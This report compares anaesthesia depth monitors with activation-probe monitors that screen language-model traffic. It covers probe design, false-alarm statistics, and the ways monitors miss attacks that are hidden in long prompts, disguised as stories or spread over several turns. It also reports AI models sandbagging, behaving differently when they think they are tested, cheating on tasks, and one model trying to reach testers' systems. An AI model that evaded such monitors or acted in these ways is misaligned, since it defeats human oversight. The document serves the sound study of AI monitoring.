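The audit recorded which gas alarms were on, but not what anaesthetists did when one sounded, and it collected no comparable figures for BIS alarms. We therefore know about failures to respond to a high BIS mainly from individual cases.

Ignoring a high score may also be reasonable. One patient in the national audit, who gave a vague account of awareness, had a BIS that rose briefly to 65 after the incision but was otherwise below 45. Pandit and Nimmo say nobody knows how far above 60 the score must go, or for how long, before a patient is likely to remember anything. Almost none of the B-Aware patients whose scores exceeded 60 were aware, so an anaesthetist who dismisses a brief rise to 65 will nearly always be right.

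### The argument that monitors are underused

Berger-Estilita and colleagues think not monitoring the brain at all is the greater danger. They set out three conditions for a useful monitor: it should measure something essential, clinicians should be able to change what it measures in a way that plausibly helps, and using it should improve patients' outcomes. They say that EEG monitoring clearly meets the first two, and that critics reject it on the third, which other monitors never had to meet.

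Their main example is the pulse oximeter. To approve one, regulators require a typical error of no more than 3%, but no proof that it saves lives. Carbon dioxide monitors and blood pressure cuffs also became standard without large trials. In 2025 a large trial found no clinical benefit from preventing low blood pressure, yet anaesthetists still measure blood pressure and treat it when it is low. Berger-Estilita and colleagues ask why the brain, the organ that anaesthetics are meant to affect, should be the exception that clinicians may leave unmonitored.

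They are right that the standards differ, but BIS would also struggle to meet the oximeter's standard. A company can check an oximeter by measuring oxygen in a blood sample. There is no agreed measurement of consciousness for checking a depth index, so the evidence has to come more from outcome trials. The blood pressure trial is also a weaker parallel than it seems. It compared proactive with reactive treatment, which both depend on measuring blood pressure, so it tested a way of acting on the reading rather than the value of having one. The same distinction also supports Berger-Estilita and colleagues, since a trial such as ENGAGES-Canada tested only one way of acting on the EEG.

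They also argue that a sensor on the forehead does almost no harm and that the clinician can ignore it. That is true of the sensor, but the risk comes from how people use the score, as the two low-dose patients in the national audit show. Relying on clinical signs alone can also cause harm. About half of Knudsen and Lindberg's respondents thought such signs were as good as a depth monitor, and almost as many thought they were better.

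Davies and Kane tried to estimate the harm from underuse. They looked for UK patients similar to those in the Balanced delirium sub-study and found that 58% had no EEG monitor. Assuming that targeted monitoring prevents one case of delirium for every ten patients, they calculated that it might prevent 4,800 to 5,000 cases a year. But the sub-study monitored both groups and compared a BIS target of 50 with one of 35, so the estimate applies only if unmonitored patients are now as deeply anaesthetised as the deep group was. In the 2025 Chinese trial, patients under routine care already averaged 46, so the true number could be far smaller.

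Pandit and Nimmo doubt the case for universal monitoring, but they still find monitoring logical for intravenous anaesthesia with a muscle relaxant. They disagree with supporters of universal monitoring mainly about patients anaesthetised with gas, very few of whom have a brain monitor in the UK.

### Teaching anaesthetists to read the EEG

Supporters and critics also agree that anaesthetists should look beyond the index. Berger-Estilita and colleagues compare reading only the number to using a heart tracing only to count beats. They want anaesthetists to learn to read the raw waveform and the spectrogram, a coloured chart of each frequency's strength over time. Schuller and Ly, who are much more critical of the indices, consider a waveform display essential so that anaesthetists can check that the monitor is analysing a valid signal. *Electroencephalography* notes that two American groups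 made a similar recommendation in a joint statement in 2019.

Many anaesthetists are not ready to do this. In the eight-hospital audit, only 53% felt very or completely confident using an EEG monitor. In Zhan and colleagues' survey, 65% considered the number, the trace and the burst suppression ratio equally important, but of those who chose one, five times as many chose the number as the trace. The California Society of Anesthesiologists says that EEG training is not part of the standard curriculum for US trainees. It also shows that changing the display's amplitude setting can make the same EEG look different, so readers have to learn how the display works as well as how to interpret brain waves.

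*Consensus document on electroencephalography education in anaesthesiology* (2026) lists what a panel of experts agreed anaesthetists should learn. This includes placing the electrodes correctly, fixing common technical problems, recognising burst suppression and knowing how different drugs change the raw EEG.

*Advancing electroencephalography education in anesthesiology*, a 2025 review that Berger-Estilita co-wrote, reports that even one short, structured training session significantly improves anaesthetists' reading of the EEG waveform. It explains that the waveform is irregular in people who are awake and much more predictable under propofol or gas. *Practical training of anesthesia clinicians* describes a 35-minute session with a test before and after. Participants had to classify each EEG as wakefulness, one of two kinds of anaesthesia, or burst suppression, and say whether the index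 disagreed with the waveform. Anaesthetists would need that second skill to catch a misleading score.

Longer courses also make anaesthetists more confident. After the course described in *Introducing the Safe Brain Initiative's EEG boot camp for anaesthesia*, participants' ratings of their own knowledge rose from 1.9 to 4.0 on a scale of 0 to 5. Their willingness to use EEG monitoring rose less, from 3.0 to 3.8. Participants rated themselves just after a course they had chosen to take, so the ratings are weak evidence of skill. Test scores are better evidence, but they can't show whether trained anaesthetists make better decisions during operations or whether patients benefit.

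Someone skilled at reading brain waves might have recognised that Schuller's paralysed volunteers were awake, because their waves hardly changed while BIS fell. But three conscious responders in Gaskell's study had the alpha-delta pattern that many anaesthetists take as a sign of unconsciousness. Training could reduce the errors that come from the BIS formula, but not those that occur because a conscious brain sometimes produces the same waves as an unconscious one.

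## Tests of single-score monitors in language models

Aspect never published the formula behind BIS, and outsiders needed more than twenty years to recover it. Engineers who build activation probes usually publish their formulas, and many test the probes on models that anyone can download. We therefore know a good deal about how these probes calculate a score and how well they perform on test sets, but much less about how well they perform with real users.

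### From activations to an alarm

To build a probe, engineers choose which layer of the model to take activations from. Kramár and colleagues used a layer halfway through Gemini. Tsatsos (2026) tried every layer of four open models and kept whichever worked best on the training examples (*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*). In one 32-layer model, the best layer ranged from 12 to 23 depending on the examples, so probably no single layer is always the right choice.

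At each token, the chosen layer produces a list of activations, 4,096 of them in Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. The simplest probe averages their weighted sum over all the tokens and adds a constant. It then uses the logistic function to convert the total $z$ into the score $s$:

$$s = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

An invented model with only three activations per token shows the arithmetic. Suppose the monitor's weights are 2, −1 and 0.5, its constant is −1, and its alarm sounds when the score is above 0.6. A user sends a harmful request of four tokens.

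| Token | Activations | Weighted sum |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.2, 0.4, 0.0 | 0.4 − 0.4 + 0.0 = 0.0 |
| 2 | 1.0, 0.2, 0.4 | 2.0 − 0.2 + 0.2 = 2.0 |
| 3 | 2.0, 0.5, 1.0 | 4.0 − 0.5 + 0.5 = 4.0 |
| 4 | 0.5, 1.2, 0.4 | 1.0 − 1.2 + 0.2 = 0.0 |

The average is 6 ÷ 4 = 1.5, so $z$ is 0.5, the score is 0.62, and the alarm sounds. If the user pastes the same request into a longer document, adding 96 tokens whose weighted sums are all 0, the average falls to 0.06 and the score to 0.28. The alarm then does not sound, although the harmful request is still there.

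An engineer could use the highest weighted sum instead of the average. The score would then be 0.95 with or without the extra text. But a long harmless document contains so many tokens that one will eventually have a high sum by chance. Google DeepMind encountered both problems.

### Where probes run

Researchers first used probes to find out what information a model's layers contain. Two studies from 2025 helped turn them into monitors. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues trained linear probes to detect deception, and McKenzie and colleagues trained probes to detect high-stakes conversations. Kramár and colleagues credit both with showing that probes can work reliably, often earlier and with less computation than classifiers that read the text. McKenzie's team also used a probe to decide which conversations a larger model should check. Google DeepMind and Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models,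 have both developed this arrangement further.

In 2025 Anthropic tested several monitors that need little computation and reuse a model's activations. The best one added a single layer's worth of computation and detected slightly more misuse than a separate classifier that increased computation by about 25%. Anthropic cautioned that testers should try to evade such monitors before anyone relies on these results.

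Anthropic has since built a two-stage system. According to Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers*, a probe on Claude's activations screens all traffic and passes suspicious exchanges to a more powerful classifier, and the whole system increases computation by about 1%. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), the accompanying paper, reports that the system uses a fortieth as much computation as the earlier classifier and refuses 0.05% of real traffic. The paper's conference abstract reports only a 5.4-fold reduction and presents the probes as an addition, so the probe may account for much of the fortyfold reduction. NeuralTrust, a security company, says that Anthropic uses the same two-stage design to block cyberattack requests to Claude Opus 5.

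United Nations University's *From catching bad words to understanding bad intent* adds that the probe flags about 5.5% of exchanges, and that the final decision weights the probe's score at 55% and the classifier's at 45%. If the 5.5% and the 0.05% describe the same traffic, the second stage clears about 109 of every 110 exchanges that the probe flags. A false alarm from the probe uses only a little computing time, so Anthropic can tolerate far more of them than it could if each one blocked a user.

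### What broke when Gemini's inputs grew longer

Kramár and colleagues built their probes for Gemini 2.5 Flash, a 2025 model that accepts about a million tokens at once. They trained most of the probes on short prompts, because training on very long ones cost 22 times as much. To test the probes on long prompts, they added whole collections of code before or after short requests for help with a cyberattack. They made harmless long prompts in a similar way, and these averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

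| Monitor | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | False alarms on long harmless prompts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear probe, average of all tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention probe | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Linear probe, highest moving average | 11.4% | 1.7% | 13.6% |
| Attention probe, highest token | 8.4% | 0.0% | 44.0% |
| Rolling attention probe | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Attention probe trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% |
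| Gemini 2.5 Flash reading the prompt | 8.6% | 6.1% | 0.7% |

The linear probe that averaged all tokens caught most short attacks but almost no long ones, for the same reason as in the invented example. An attention probe, which learns to give suspicious tokens more weight in the average, still missed 88% of long attacks. Each harmless token gets little weight, but hundreds of thousands of them together can outweigh a short harmful request.

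Using the highest token score solved that problem but caused false alarms on 44% of harmless long prompts. The researchers preferred a compromise, the rolling attention probe, which calculates an attention-weighted average within each stretch of ten tokens and uses the highest of these averages. This makes it harder for one odd token to set off the alarm and prevents distant text from diluting a harmful passage. In the invented example, a window of four tokens with ordinary averaging would keep the score at 0.62 however much harmless text surrounded the request.

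This design did almost as well as a probe trained on long prompts, so a better way of combining tokens can largely replace expensive training data. An automated search through about 2,500 designs also produced probes that use the highest-scoring tokens. The choice of design mattered much more than the random starting point for training. Kramár and colleagues trained each probe from 100 random starting points, and picking the best of the 100 usually helped only slightly.

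The rolling probe also missed 26% of attacks that developed over several turns of conversation and 42% of attacks that another model had disguised as part of a story. Gemini 2.5 Flash, reading the same prompts as text, missed 14% and 21% respectively.

Attacks are rare in ordinary traffic, so most alarms can be false even when the false alarm rate is low. The rolling probe raised a false alarm on 0.7% of short, harmless coding prompts. If one request in 10,000 were an attack, then among a million requests the probe would catch about 91 of the 100 attacks and flag about 7,000 harmless requests, so only one alarm in 78 would be real. Kramár and colleagues expected this, so they weighted errors on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as missed attacks when choosing thresholds.

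### Pairing a probe with a larger model

A second, more careful check can remove many of these false alarms. Kramár and colleagues gave the probe two thresholds. The system treats a request as harmless if its score is below the lower threshold and as an attack if its score is above the upper one. A language model reads and classifies the requests in between.

When the probe passed about 8% of cases to Gemini 2.5 Flash, the pair made fewer errors, weighted by importance, than either did alone. The error bars are wide, so more data could change the ranking. Passing on more cases beyond the best point made the results worse, so the probe was right about some requests that the language model got wrong, and each monitor can correct some of the other's mistakes.

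Kramár and colleagues have not published how many attacks the probes now running in Gemini catch in real use.

### A monitor with an AUROC of 0.92 that caught nothing

In *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, Gao (2026) tested whether probes could predict when an AI agent would obey an instruction that an attacker had hidden in something it read, a trick called prompt injection. AI agents are language models that carry out tasks with tools such as email or a web browser. Gao's agent was Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, and the tasks came from AgentDojo, a public set of such attacks. The probes used the agent's activations from after it had read the hidden instruction but before it acted.

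An agent can behave differently on each attempt, so Gao ran every case ten times. A case counted as caught if the alarm sounded on at least one attempt in which the agent obeyed the attacker. It counted as a false alarm if the alarm sounded on at least one safe attempt. Of the 82 test cases, 38 had at least one unsafe attempt, 75 had at least one safe attempt, and 31 had both.

One monitor averaged the activations over the whole request and ranked individual attempts well, with an AUROC of 0.92. Gao then used separate cases to set a threshold meant to keep false alarms to 5%. At that threshold, the monitor caught none of the 38 cases. It caught four at a looser threshold meant for 10% false alarms.

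An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose that 90 of 100 harmless cases score below 50 and the other ten score between 80 and 90, while every dangerous case scores between 60 and 70. A dangerous case outscores a harmless one 90% of the time, so the AUROC is 0.90. But to keep false alarms to 5%, the threshold has to be above 80, and no dangerous case scores that high. AUROC summarises performance across all possible thresholds, including many that would produce too many false alarms to be usable.

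Gao's way of counting made the task harder still, because the threshold had to be high enough for the highest-scoring safe attempt in each case, whereas the AUROC compared single attempts.

Two other monitors gave more false alarms than intended. One used only the activations at the last token, and the other combined these with information from the text. Gao set their thresholds for a 10% false alarm rate, but the rates on the test cases were 18.7% and 20.0%. A monitor that used only the text also reached 20.0%, so using activations did not cause the excess. If the test cases had resembled those used to set the threshold, a rate of 18.7% or more would have occurred less than 0.2% of the time. The two sets contained different tasks, and the threshold that suited one did not suit the other. Similarly, a BIS limit that suits younger patients can be misleading in older ones.

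The overall rates also don't show how results differed between kinds of task. At the 5% setting, the last-token, combined and text-only monitors caught attacks only in tasks set in the chat program Slack. The text-only monitor's false alarms were also all in Slack tasks, affecting 14% of those cases but under 3% of cases overall.

Gao does not present these results as typical. The test used one small model and one kind of attack, and its 38 dangerous cases were two fewer than the minimum set in advance. Catching none of 38 is consistent with a true detection rate of up to about 9%. The result for the monitor that caught none also came from a secondary analysis, although Gao had specified it beforehand. Detection also depended on the number of attempts allowed per case. At the 5% setting, the text-only monitor caught 2 of 38 attacks under the main rule of ten attempts and 5 of 14 with one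 attempt.

### How false alarms add up over repeated checks

A monitor may check the same task many times, for instance before each action an agent takes. Suppose it has a 5% chance of a false alarm at each check and the checks are independent. The chance that it stays silent through ten checks is $0.95^{10}$, or about 60%. The chance of at least one false alarm is therefore:

$$1 - (1 - 0.05)^{10} = 0.401$$

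So a 5% rate per check becomes 40% for a task with ten checks and 64% for one with 20. To keep the rate for ten checks at 5%, the engineer would have to reduce the rate per check to about 0.5%.

In practice, checks on the same task are rarely independent, because one odd phrase may raise every score. With ten checks that each have a 5% false alarm rate, the share of tasks with at least one false alarm could be anywhere from 5%, if the false alarms always occur together, to 50%, if they never overlap. We can't work out where a monitor falls in that range from the rate per check alone.

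### How many harmless cases it takes to set a threshold

An engineer who wants at most 5% false alarms could collect scores from harmless cases and set the threshold at the highest score. With only a few cases, that score may be too low by chance. Gao calculates how many cases are enough.

Consider the score that exactly 5% of all harmless cases exceed. The engineer's threshold is too low only if every case in the sample falls below that score. Each case has a 95% chance of doing so, so with $m$ independent cases the probability is $0.95^m$. For 95% confidence, this probability must be no more than 5%:

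$$0.95^m \le 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad m \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.95} = 58.4$$

The engineer therefore needs at least 59 cases for a limit of 5%. A limit of 10% requires only 29 cases, but a limit of 0.1% requires 2,995 and is more realistic for a service with millions of users. With more cases than the minimum, the engineer can lower the threshold a little. Gao had 100 harmless cases from AgentDojo, which allowed the second-highest score to be used for the 5% limit and the fifth-highest for the 10% limit.

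Only independent cases count when setting an alarm threshold, and many readings from one task may amount to a single case. In another of Gao's tests, Qwen2.5-7B used a web browser to work in a customer database, and the monitor's score was used to predict which tasks would fail. Its AUROC was 0.87. But Gao had only 23 independent harmless tasks for setting the threshold, too few even for a 10% limit on false alarms, and so set none. Without a threshold, the monitor could not raise any alarms, and Gao rightly does not count the absence of false alarms as a success.

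Even a sample of 59 cases does not guarantee that the monitor will catch any given number of attacks. The 5% limit also holds only if later cases resemble the sample, and in AgentDojo they did not.

### Where probes improved detection

Activations clearly helped in Gao's other two tests. One used the high-stakes conversations that McKenzie and colleagues collected. In the other, the monitor had to predict whether Llama-3.2-3B, another small model, would refuse a request, and it had to do so before the model wrote anything. The table shows the share of cases caught by a text-only monitor and by one that also used activations.

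| Test | AUROC with activations | Text only, 5% setting | With activations, 5% setting | Text only, 10% setting | With activations, 10% setting |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| High-stakes conversations | 0.96 | 38% | 64% | 67% | 74% |
| Refusals | 0.93 | 61% | 72% | 74% | 78% |
| Prompt injection | 0.80 | 5% | 3% | 58% | 58% |
| Failed browser tasks | 0.87 | No threshold | No threshold | No threshold | No threshold |

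The gain of 26 percentage points on high-stakes conversations is large, but the text-only monitor there was simple and looked at words. On refusals, the text-only monitor also had forecasts from a larger language model, and activations still added 11 points. When Gao left out the refusal requests that had appeared in the training data, about a fifth of the total, the gain was still 8 points. At the 10% setting, the gains were smaller, and the confidence interval for high-stakes conversations included zero.

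Neither monitor reached Gao's target of catching 80% of cases at both settings. That target is a judgment call, and a monitor that catches 72% may be well worth using if running it takes almost no resources.

Gao also retrained the refusal monitor to do well at low false-alarm rates instead of across all thresholds. Its AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but at the 10% setting it caught more cases (81% compared with 78%) and had fewer false alarms. An engineer choosing between the two by AUROC would have rejected the one that worked better at that setting. A similar attempt at the 5% setting failed, so the method isn't yet reliable.

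### What activations can add to the text

Activations may seem to reveal something that the text does not. In one sense they can't. A model calculates its activations from the text in front of it by a fixed procedure. Anyone with the full text and a copy of the model could repeat the calculation and get the same activations. So any score that a probe can calculate from the activations is also a score that someone could calculate from the text. Gao writes this as

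$$I(Y; A \mid O) = 0$$

where $Y$ is the behaviour to predict, $A$ the activations and $O$ everything the model was given. Once we know $O$, learning $A$ tells us nothing more about $Y$.

Probes can still be useful because activations can hold the information in a text in a more convenient form. The language model has already interpreted the text, and a probe can use the result with little extra computation. A small text classifier would have to learn the same interpretation from scratch, possibly from a few hundred examples. Activations can also add information if the other monitor receives only part of the model's input, such as the user's message without the developer's instructions.

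In *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?*, Oldfield, Im and colleagues (2026) gave four models stories from people who asked whether they had behaved badly, along with a hint about the answer the person wanted. A monitor then had to detect whether the hint had changed the model's answer. Some monitors used the model's internal state from the original conversation, while others used the same model's state after it had reread the conversation in a reformatted or reworded version.

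Monitors that used the original activations had AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.98. Those that used a reformatted copy of the same text did nearly as well, and across all the experiments the original activations added at most 0.014 to the AUROC of the best alternative. They helped more in cases where rewording the story changed whether the hint had an effect. These monitors were more elaborate than ordinary probes, but the result fits Gao's argument. The original activations are useful more because they avoid a second reading of the text than because they add information.

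### Whether the probe detects harm or alarming words

A probe might also learn to detect keywords instead of harm, because the harmful requests in its training data often contain different words from the harmless ones. Tsatsos describes a study by Wang and colleagues in which probes for malicious requests relied on trigger words and typical phrasing. Classifiers that only counted words did just as well as the probes, and both failed on new kinds of data.

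Tsatsos therefore trained probes on XSTest, a set of 450 prompts in which harmless and harmful prompts alike contain alarming words. For example, the harmless prompt "How can I kill a Python process?" is paired with a harmful one about how to kill a person. The probes had learned more than a list of words, since on prompt types left out of training they had AUROCs of 0.88 to 0.93, while the best text-only classifier reached 0.73.

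The probes' advantage over the text classifier shrank on OR-Bench, a second set written by other researchers, where the probes scored 0.67 to 0.84 and the classifier scored 0.64. At their default threshold, the probes flagged at most 3% of ordinary instructions but 29 to 42% of harmless prompts that sounded dangerous.

The thresholds did not transfer between datasets either. For each probe, Tsatsos set a threshold that caught 90% of the harmful prompts in XSTest. On OR-Bench, these thresholds caught between 19 and 34% of the harmful prompts. An engineer who had tested only on XSTest would have greatly underestimated how many the probes would miss on OR-Bench.

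### When the model changes but the probe does not

Companies often modify a model after release, and a probe trained on the old version may no longer work well on the new one. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained probes on two small open models, then updated the models in twelve ways while leaving the probes unchanged. The probes covered harmful requests, high-stakes situations, private information, and the difference between unsafe requests and safe ones that resemble them.

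Updates that compressed the model by storing its weights with less precision did little harm to the probes. The AUROC fell by 0.05 or more in only about 2% of comparisons, and no probe became unusable by Duan's standard (an AUROC below 0.70). Fine-tuning, in which engineers train the model further on new examples, did much more harm. The AUROC fell by at least 0.05 in 43 to 54% of comparisons, depending on the method, and about one in seven probes became unusable.

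Private-information probes had large drops most often, in 57% of comparisons across all the updates, compared with 8% for the probes that distinguished unsafe requests from similar safe ones.

AUROC also understated the loss in performance. For the high-stakes probes, the median fall in AUROC was only 0.014, but at a threshold that allowed 1% false alarms, the median share of cases caught fell by about 12 percentage points.

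The updated model usually still contained the information. New probes that Duan trained on it recovered a median of 98% of the lost performance. Duan also repaired old probes without retraining them, by running the same unlabelled prompts through the old and new models, calculating how to convert the new activations into the old form, and applying the original probe to the result. This worked for all 111 stale probes in a separate test. The standard was lenient, since a repair counted if it recovered half of the loss or brought the AUROC above 0.70. Duan did not show that the old alarm thresholds worked again.

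Tsatsos found less damage to probes from two updates that seem at least as drastic. One was distillation, which trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one, and the other was the training that turns a raw model into a chat assistant. The direction in the activations that separates harmful from harmless prompts rotated by 17 to 35 degrees, but the probes' AUROC on XSTest changed by no more than 0.03.

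The two studies disagree less than they seem to. Duan also used XSTest for the probes that separated unsafe requests from similar safe ones, and these were the most stable of the four kinds of probe. Other probes may be more fragile because they depend on finer details, such as whether a message contains an actual phone number.

The false-alarm rate rose even where AUROC stayed stable. At the same threshold, Tsatsos's unchanged probes on the distilled models flagged 38 to 68% of the harmless prompts that sounded dangerous, up from a range of 29 to 42%.

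### When only the hardware settings change

A model's activations can also vary slightly even when the model is unchanged. Computers round numbers as they calculate, and the rounding depends on the order in which they add the numbers. That order can depend on the batch size, which is the number of users' requests the computer processes together. In *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, Khatri (2026) tested 768 probes on three open models at different batch sizes and levels of numerical precision.

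For probes that used activations from the user's prompt, only 0.076% of verdicts changed, or about one in 1,300, and accuracy never moved by more than half a percentage point. At the highest precision, changing the batch size altered none of 201,960 verdicts. Depth monitors are much less repeatable, since two identical monitors on the same patient have differed by more than 10 points.

Probes that used activations from the model's own reply varied more. A tiny rounding difference can change which of two almost equally likely words the model picks, and the rest of the reply then differs too. With a common low-precision format, changing the batch size had altered 25% of replies by the twentieth token. Across all the settings, the probes' verdicts at the twentieth token changed in 12.9% of cases where the text had diverged, but in only 0.15% where it had stayed the same. The verdicts therefore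 changed mostly because the text did, and a probe should respond to changes in the text.

The changes went in each direction about equally often, so they barely affected accuracy or AUROC. They could still matter to a company that wants to reproduce an alarm during an investigation. Khatri's probes classified film reviews and spam, which are easier tasks than detecting misuse. Safety probes often work at stricter thresholds with more borderline cases, and Khatri expects them to be more sensitive.

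### From benchmarks to real users

Benchmarks are useful because every case is labelled, which lets researchers count misses as well as false alarms. They can also compare several designs on the same cases and change one thing at a time. That is how Kramár and colleagues found that a probe with reasonable performance on short prompts missed 99% of attacks in long ones.

A company can easily measure the share of real requests its monitor blocks, which Anthropic reports as 0.05%, but it can't count the attacks the monitor misses, because nobody has labelled them. Benchmarks fill this gap only if their attacks resemble real ones. Many of the long prompts in the Gemini tests were artificial, and the test set contained a much higher proportion of attacks than ordinary traffic does.

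Attackers also change their methods once they know that a monitor exists. Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of attacks that adapt to the defence. *Constitutional Classifiers++* reports a test in which people attacked the system for more than 1,700 hours. No single method got answers to all eight forbidden questions in as much detail as an undefended model would give. This is good evidence against a single method that works on every question, but an attacker may need an answer to only one.

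The public studies are also limited by the size of the models they tested. Gao, Duan and Khatri used models small enough for outsiders to run, but companies deploy much larger ones. Google and Anthropic tested their own models, but outsiders can't rerun those tests because the data is private.

A benchmark of predictions doesn't show whether acting on an alarm helps. Gao did not measure how much harm blocking a task does or how much good stopping an attack does. He cites a study in which one monitor predicted agent failures with an AUROC of 0.94, yet intervening on its warnings could make the agent succeed less often.

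## Which lessons carry over to AI monitors, and which do not

Anaesthetists have large trials of what happens when people act on a monitor's alarm, and AI developers have almost none. Developers can test a monitor on thousands of labelled cases, which anaesthetists cannot do. Each field can therefore supply some of the evidence the other lacks, but nobody has tested whether a lesson from depth monitors improves an AI monitor. The closest work is *Explainable artificial intelligence in anesthesiology prediction models* (Wang, Song and Wang, 2026), which uses the history of BIS to advise developers of AI tools for anaesthetists, such as programs that predict low blood pressure.

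The table rates the evidence for seven rules. The ratings are judgements.

| Rule | Support from anaesthesia | Support from AI monitors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Compare the monitor with the best cheap alternative | Strong: large randomised trials | Moderate: a few benchmarks |
| Add a check that fails for different reasons | Moderate: known mechanisms and single cases | Moderate: one company's tests |
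| Reset thresholds for each population and after each change | Strong for populations, thin for changes | Strong: several studies, mostly of small models |
| Decide in advance what an alarm triggers | Weak: single cases | Weak: few tests of responses |
| Never treat silence as proof of safety | Strong: conscious people with scores in range | Strong: missed attacks in several tests |
| Show users the signal and the calculation | Moderate for finding errors, weak for helping patients | Weak: little tested |
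| Keep the score from becoming a target | Moderate: mixed trial results | Weak: mostly argument |

### Compare the monitor with the best cheap alternative

BIS reduced awareness during surgery compared with routine care, but not compared with an alarm on the anaesthetic gas dose. A company that tests a probe only against no monitor could likewise credit the probe with a benefit that a simpler safeguard would provide. That safeguard might be a classifier that uses only words, a small language model, or a rule that an agent must ask before sending email.

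In cross-checks on the training cases in Gao's prompt-injection test, the text-only monitor had an AUROC of 0.90, and adding activations lowered it to 0.89. In the final test, at the 10% setting, the text-only and combined monitors made the same decision on every dangerous case. Someone who saw only the combined monitor's results might have credited the activations for its performance.

The simpler tool doesn't always work better. In Kramár and colleagues' tests, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a small language model, missed 55% of the long attacks, while the rolling attention probe missed 3% and cost far less to run.

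Developers can make this comparison more easily than anaesthetists because they can run two monitors on the same requests. Any difference in the alarms then comes from the monitors, whereas B-Aware had to compare different patients and found only 13 cases of awareness. To learn whether the alarms help, a company would still need something like a trial. It could randomly assign low-risk tasks to two alarm policies, then count the harms prevented, the tasks wrongly stopped and the hours reviewers spent.

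### Add a check that fails for different reasons

A gas sensor measures the dose and an EEG monitor measures its effect, so they tend to fail in different circumstances. In the two low-dose cases from the national audit, BIS readings looked reassuring while the gas was well below 0.7 MAC, and a loose intravenous line can cause the opposite error. But none of the five large awareness trials used both alarms in the same group, so nobody knows how much combining them would help. Combining them would not have helped the five BAG-RECALL patients whose readings crossed neither limit.

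Kramár and colleagues also found that different monitors have different weaknesses. The rolling probe missed 2.4% of test attacks that used jailbreaks (known tricks for getting past a model's safeguards), while Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 8.7%. But the probe missed 42% of attacks disguised as stories, compared with 21% for Flash.

Suppose a company raised an alarm whenever either monitor flagged a story. If their errors were independent, the pair would miss 0.42 × 0.21, or about 9%, of the stories it should catch. If the probe missed every story that Flash missed, the pair would miss 21%, the same as Flash alone. On short, harmless coding prompts, the probe's false-alarm rate was 0.7% and Flash's was 0.3%, so the pair's rate could be as high as 1.0%.

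A second monitor is most useful when it rarely fails on the same cases as the first. Two probes that read the same layer may well miss the same things. A record of what an agent did is more independent. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reports an example from a cybersecurity test that a configuration error had made impossible to solve. The model ran code on an outside service to try to reach the institute's test systems, and this set off a security alert. That kind of alert doesn't depend on interpreting the model's activations.

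A monitor trained to copy another monitor also copies its errors. *Artificial intelligence and EEG during anesthesia* (2026) reviews several new depth monitors whose developers judged them by how closely they matched BIS, with correlations of up to 0.96. A perfect copy of BIS would, like BIS, give low scores to paralysed, conscious volunteers. One program was instead trained on experienced anaesthetists' ratings of consciousness. Its scores had an average correlation of 0.73 with those ratings, compared with 0.62 for BIS. The gain is modest and the ratings are fallible, but they don't contain BIS's particular errors. A probe trained on another AI classifier's labels has the same problem as a copy of BIS.

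### Reset the threshold for each population and after each change

The evidence for this rule is now at least as good for AI as for anaesthesia. Age, illness and drugs all shift BIS, but most studies could not show which group's score was wrong. Tsatsos and Duan had labelled cases, so they could show that a threshold set on one dataset, or before an update, caught far fewer cases on another dataset or after the update.

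Larger models may need new checks too. The blog post *Rogue AI agents* describes UK AISI's research on sandbagging, which is when a model deliberately performs below its ability. Probes for deception did well at first but worse in later experiments with larger models and harder tasks.

A monitor can perform well overall and still fail at the threshold that matters. *Artificial intelligence and EEG during anesthesia* describes a new depth monitor that had a correlation of 0.89 with BIS in 16 patients. It correctly identified 86% of awake periods but only 14% of periods of deep anaesthesia, so it would have been nearly useless to an anaesthetist trying to avoid overdoses.

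Checking every population takes many cases. By Gao's calculation, a company that wants a separate threshold for each of ten kinds of traffic would need at least 590 independent harmless cases in total to limit false alarms to 5% in each, or 29,950 for a limit of 0.1%. After an update, it could run the same saved prompts through the new model, so it would do most of the work only once. Reusing saved cases doesn't work for monitors of an agent's actions, because the updated agent may act differently.

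Even a large sample can mislead if the model behaves differently in tests. In 43% of transcripts from its audit of Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic found internal signs that the model treated the situation as a test and that this shaped a substantive choice. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how much the model's behaviour changed, or in which direction.

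An informal experiment suggests that telling a model it is being tested can change its behaviour considerably. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task that invited cheating. The model cheated in 34% of attempts, but in only 7% when peralice began the prompt by saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same statement barely affected the previous version, which went from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the work very tentative, and few real tests are labelled so plainly.

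If those rates held, 1,000 attempts would give an engineer 70 examples of cheating with the announcement and 340 without it. The 70 might also be unusual, for instance because the model could easily justify the cheating, so a detection rate measured on them could be wrong for ordinary use. This matters less for a probe that screens users' requests, because a request for a cyberattack is harmful however the model assesses it.

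### Decide in advance what an alarm triggers

In B-Aware, one awake patient had a high score and nobody acted on it. The Michigan pager messages at least listed what the anaesthetist should check. But no large awareness trial compared a fixed response with one left to the anaesthetist's judgement, so the support from anaesthesia for fixing the response in advance is little more than common sense and a few cases.

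AI developers can go further by having software carry out the response. UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) describes monitors that trigger automated safeguards or human review. A company could have the probe pause an agent and send the case to a second monitor, which would call a person only if it also flagged the case. Pausing a coding agent rarely hurts anyone, whereas an anaesthetist can't pause an operation halfway through. The rule should also cover what happens if no reviewer is free, since a pause that ends automatically after ten minutes without an answer only delays the agent.

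According to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic says that Claude sessions spend about 80% of their time waiting for human input. Pistillo and colleagues, who work at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, expect competition to push companies into handing approvals to AI as well.

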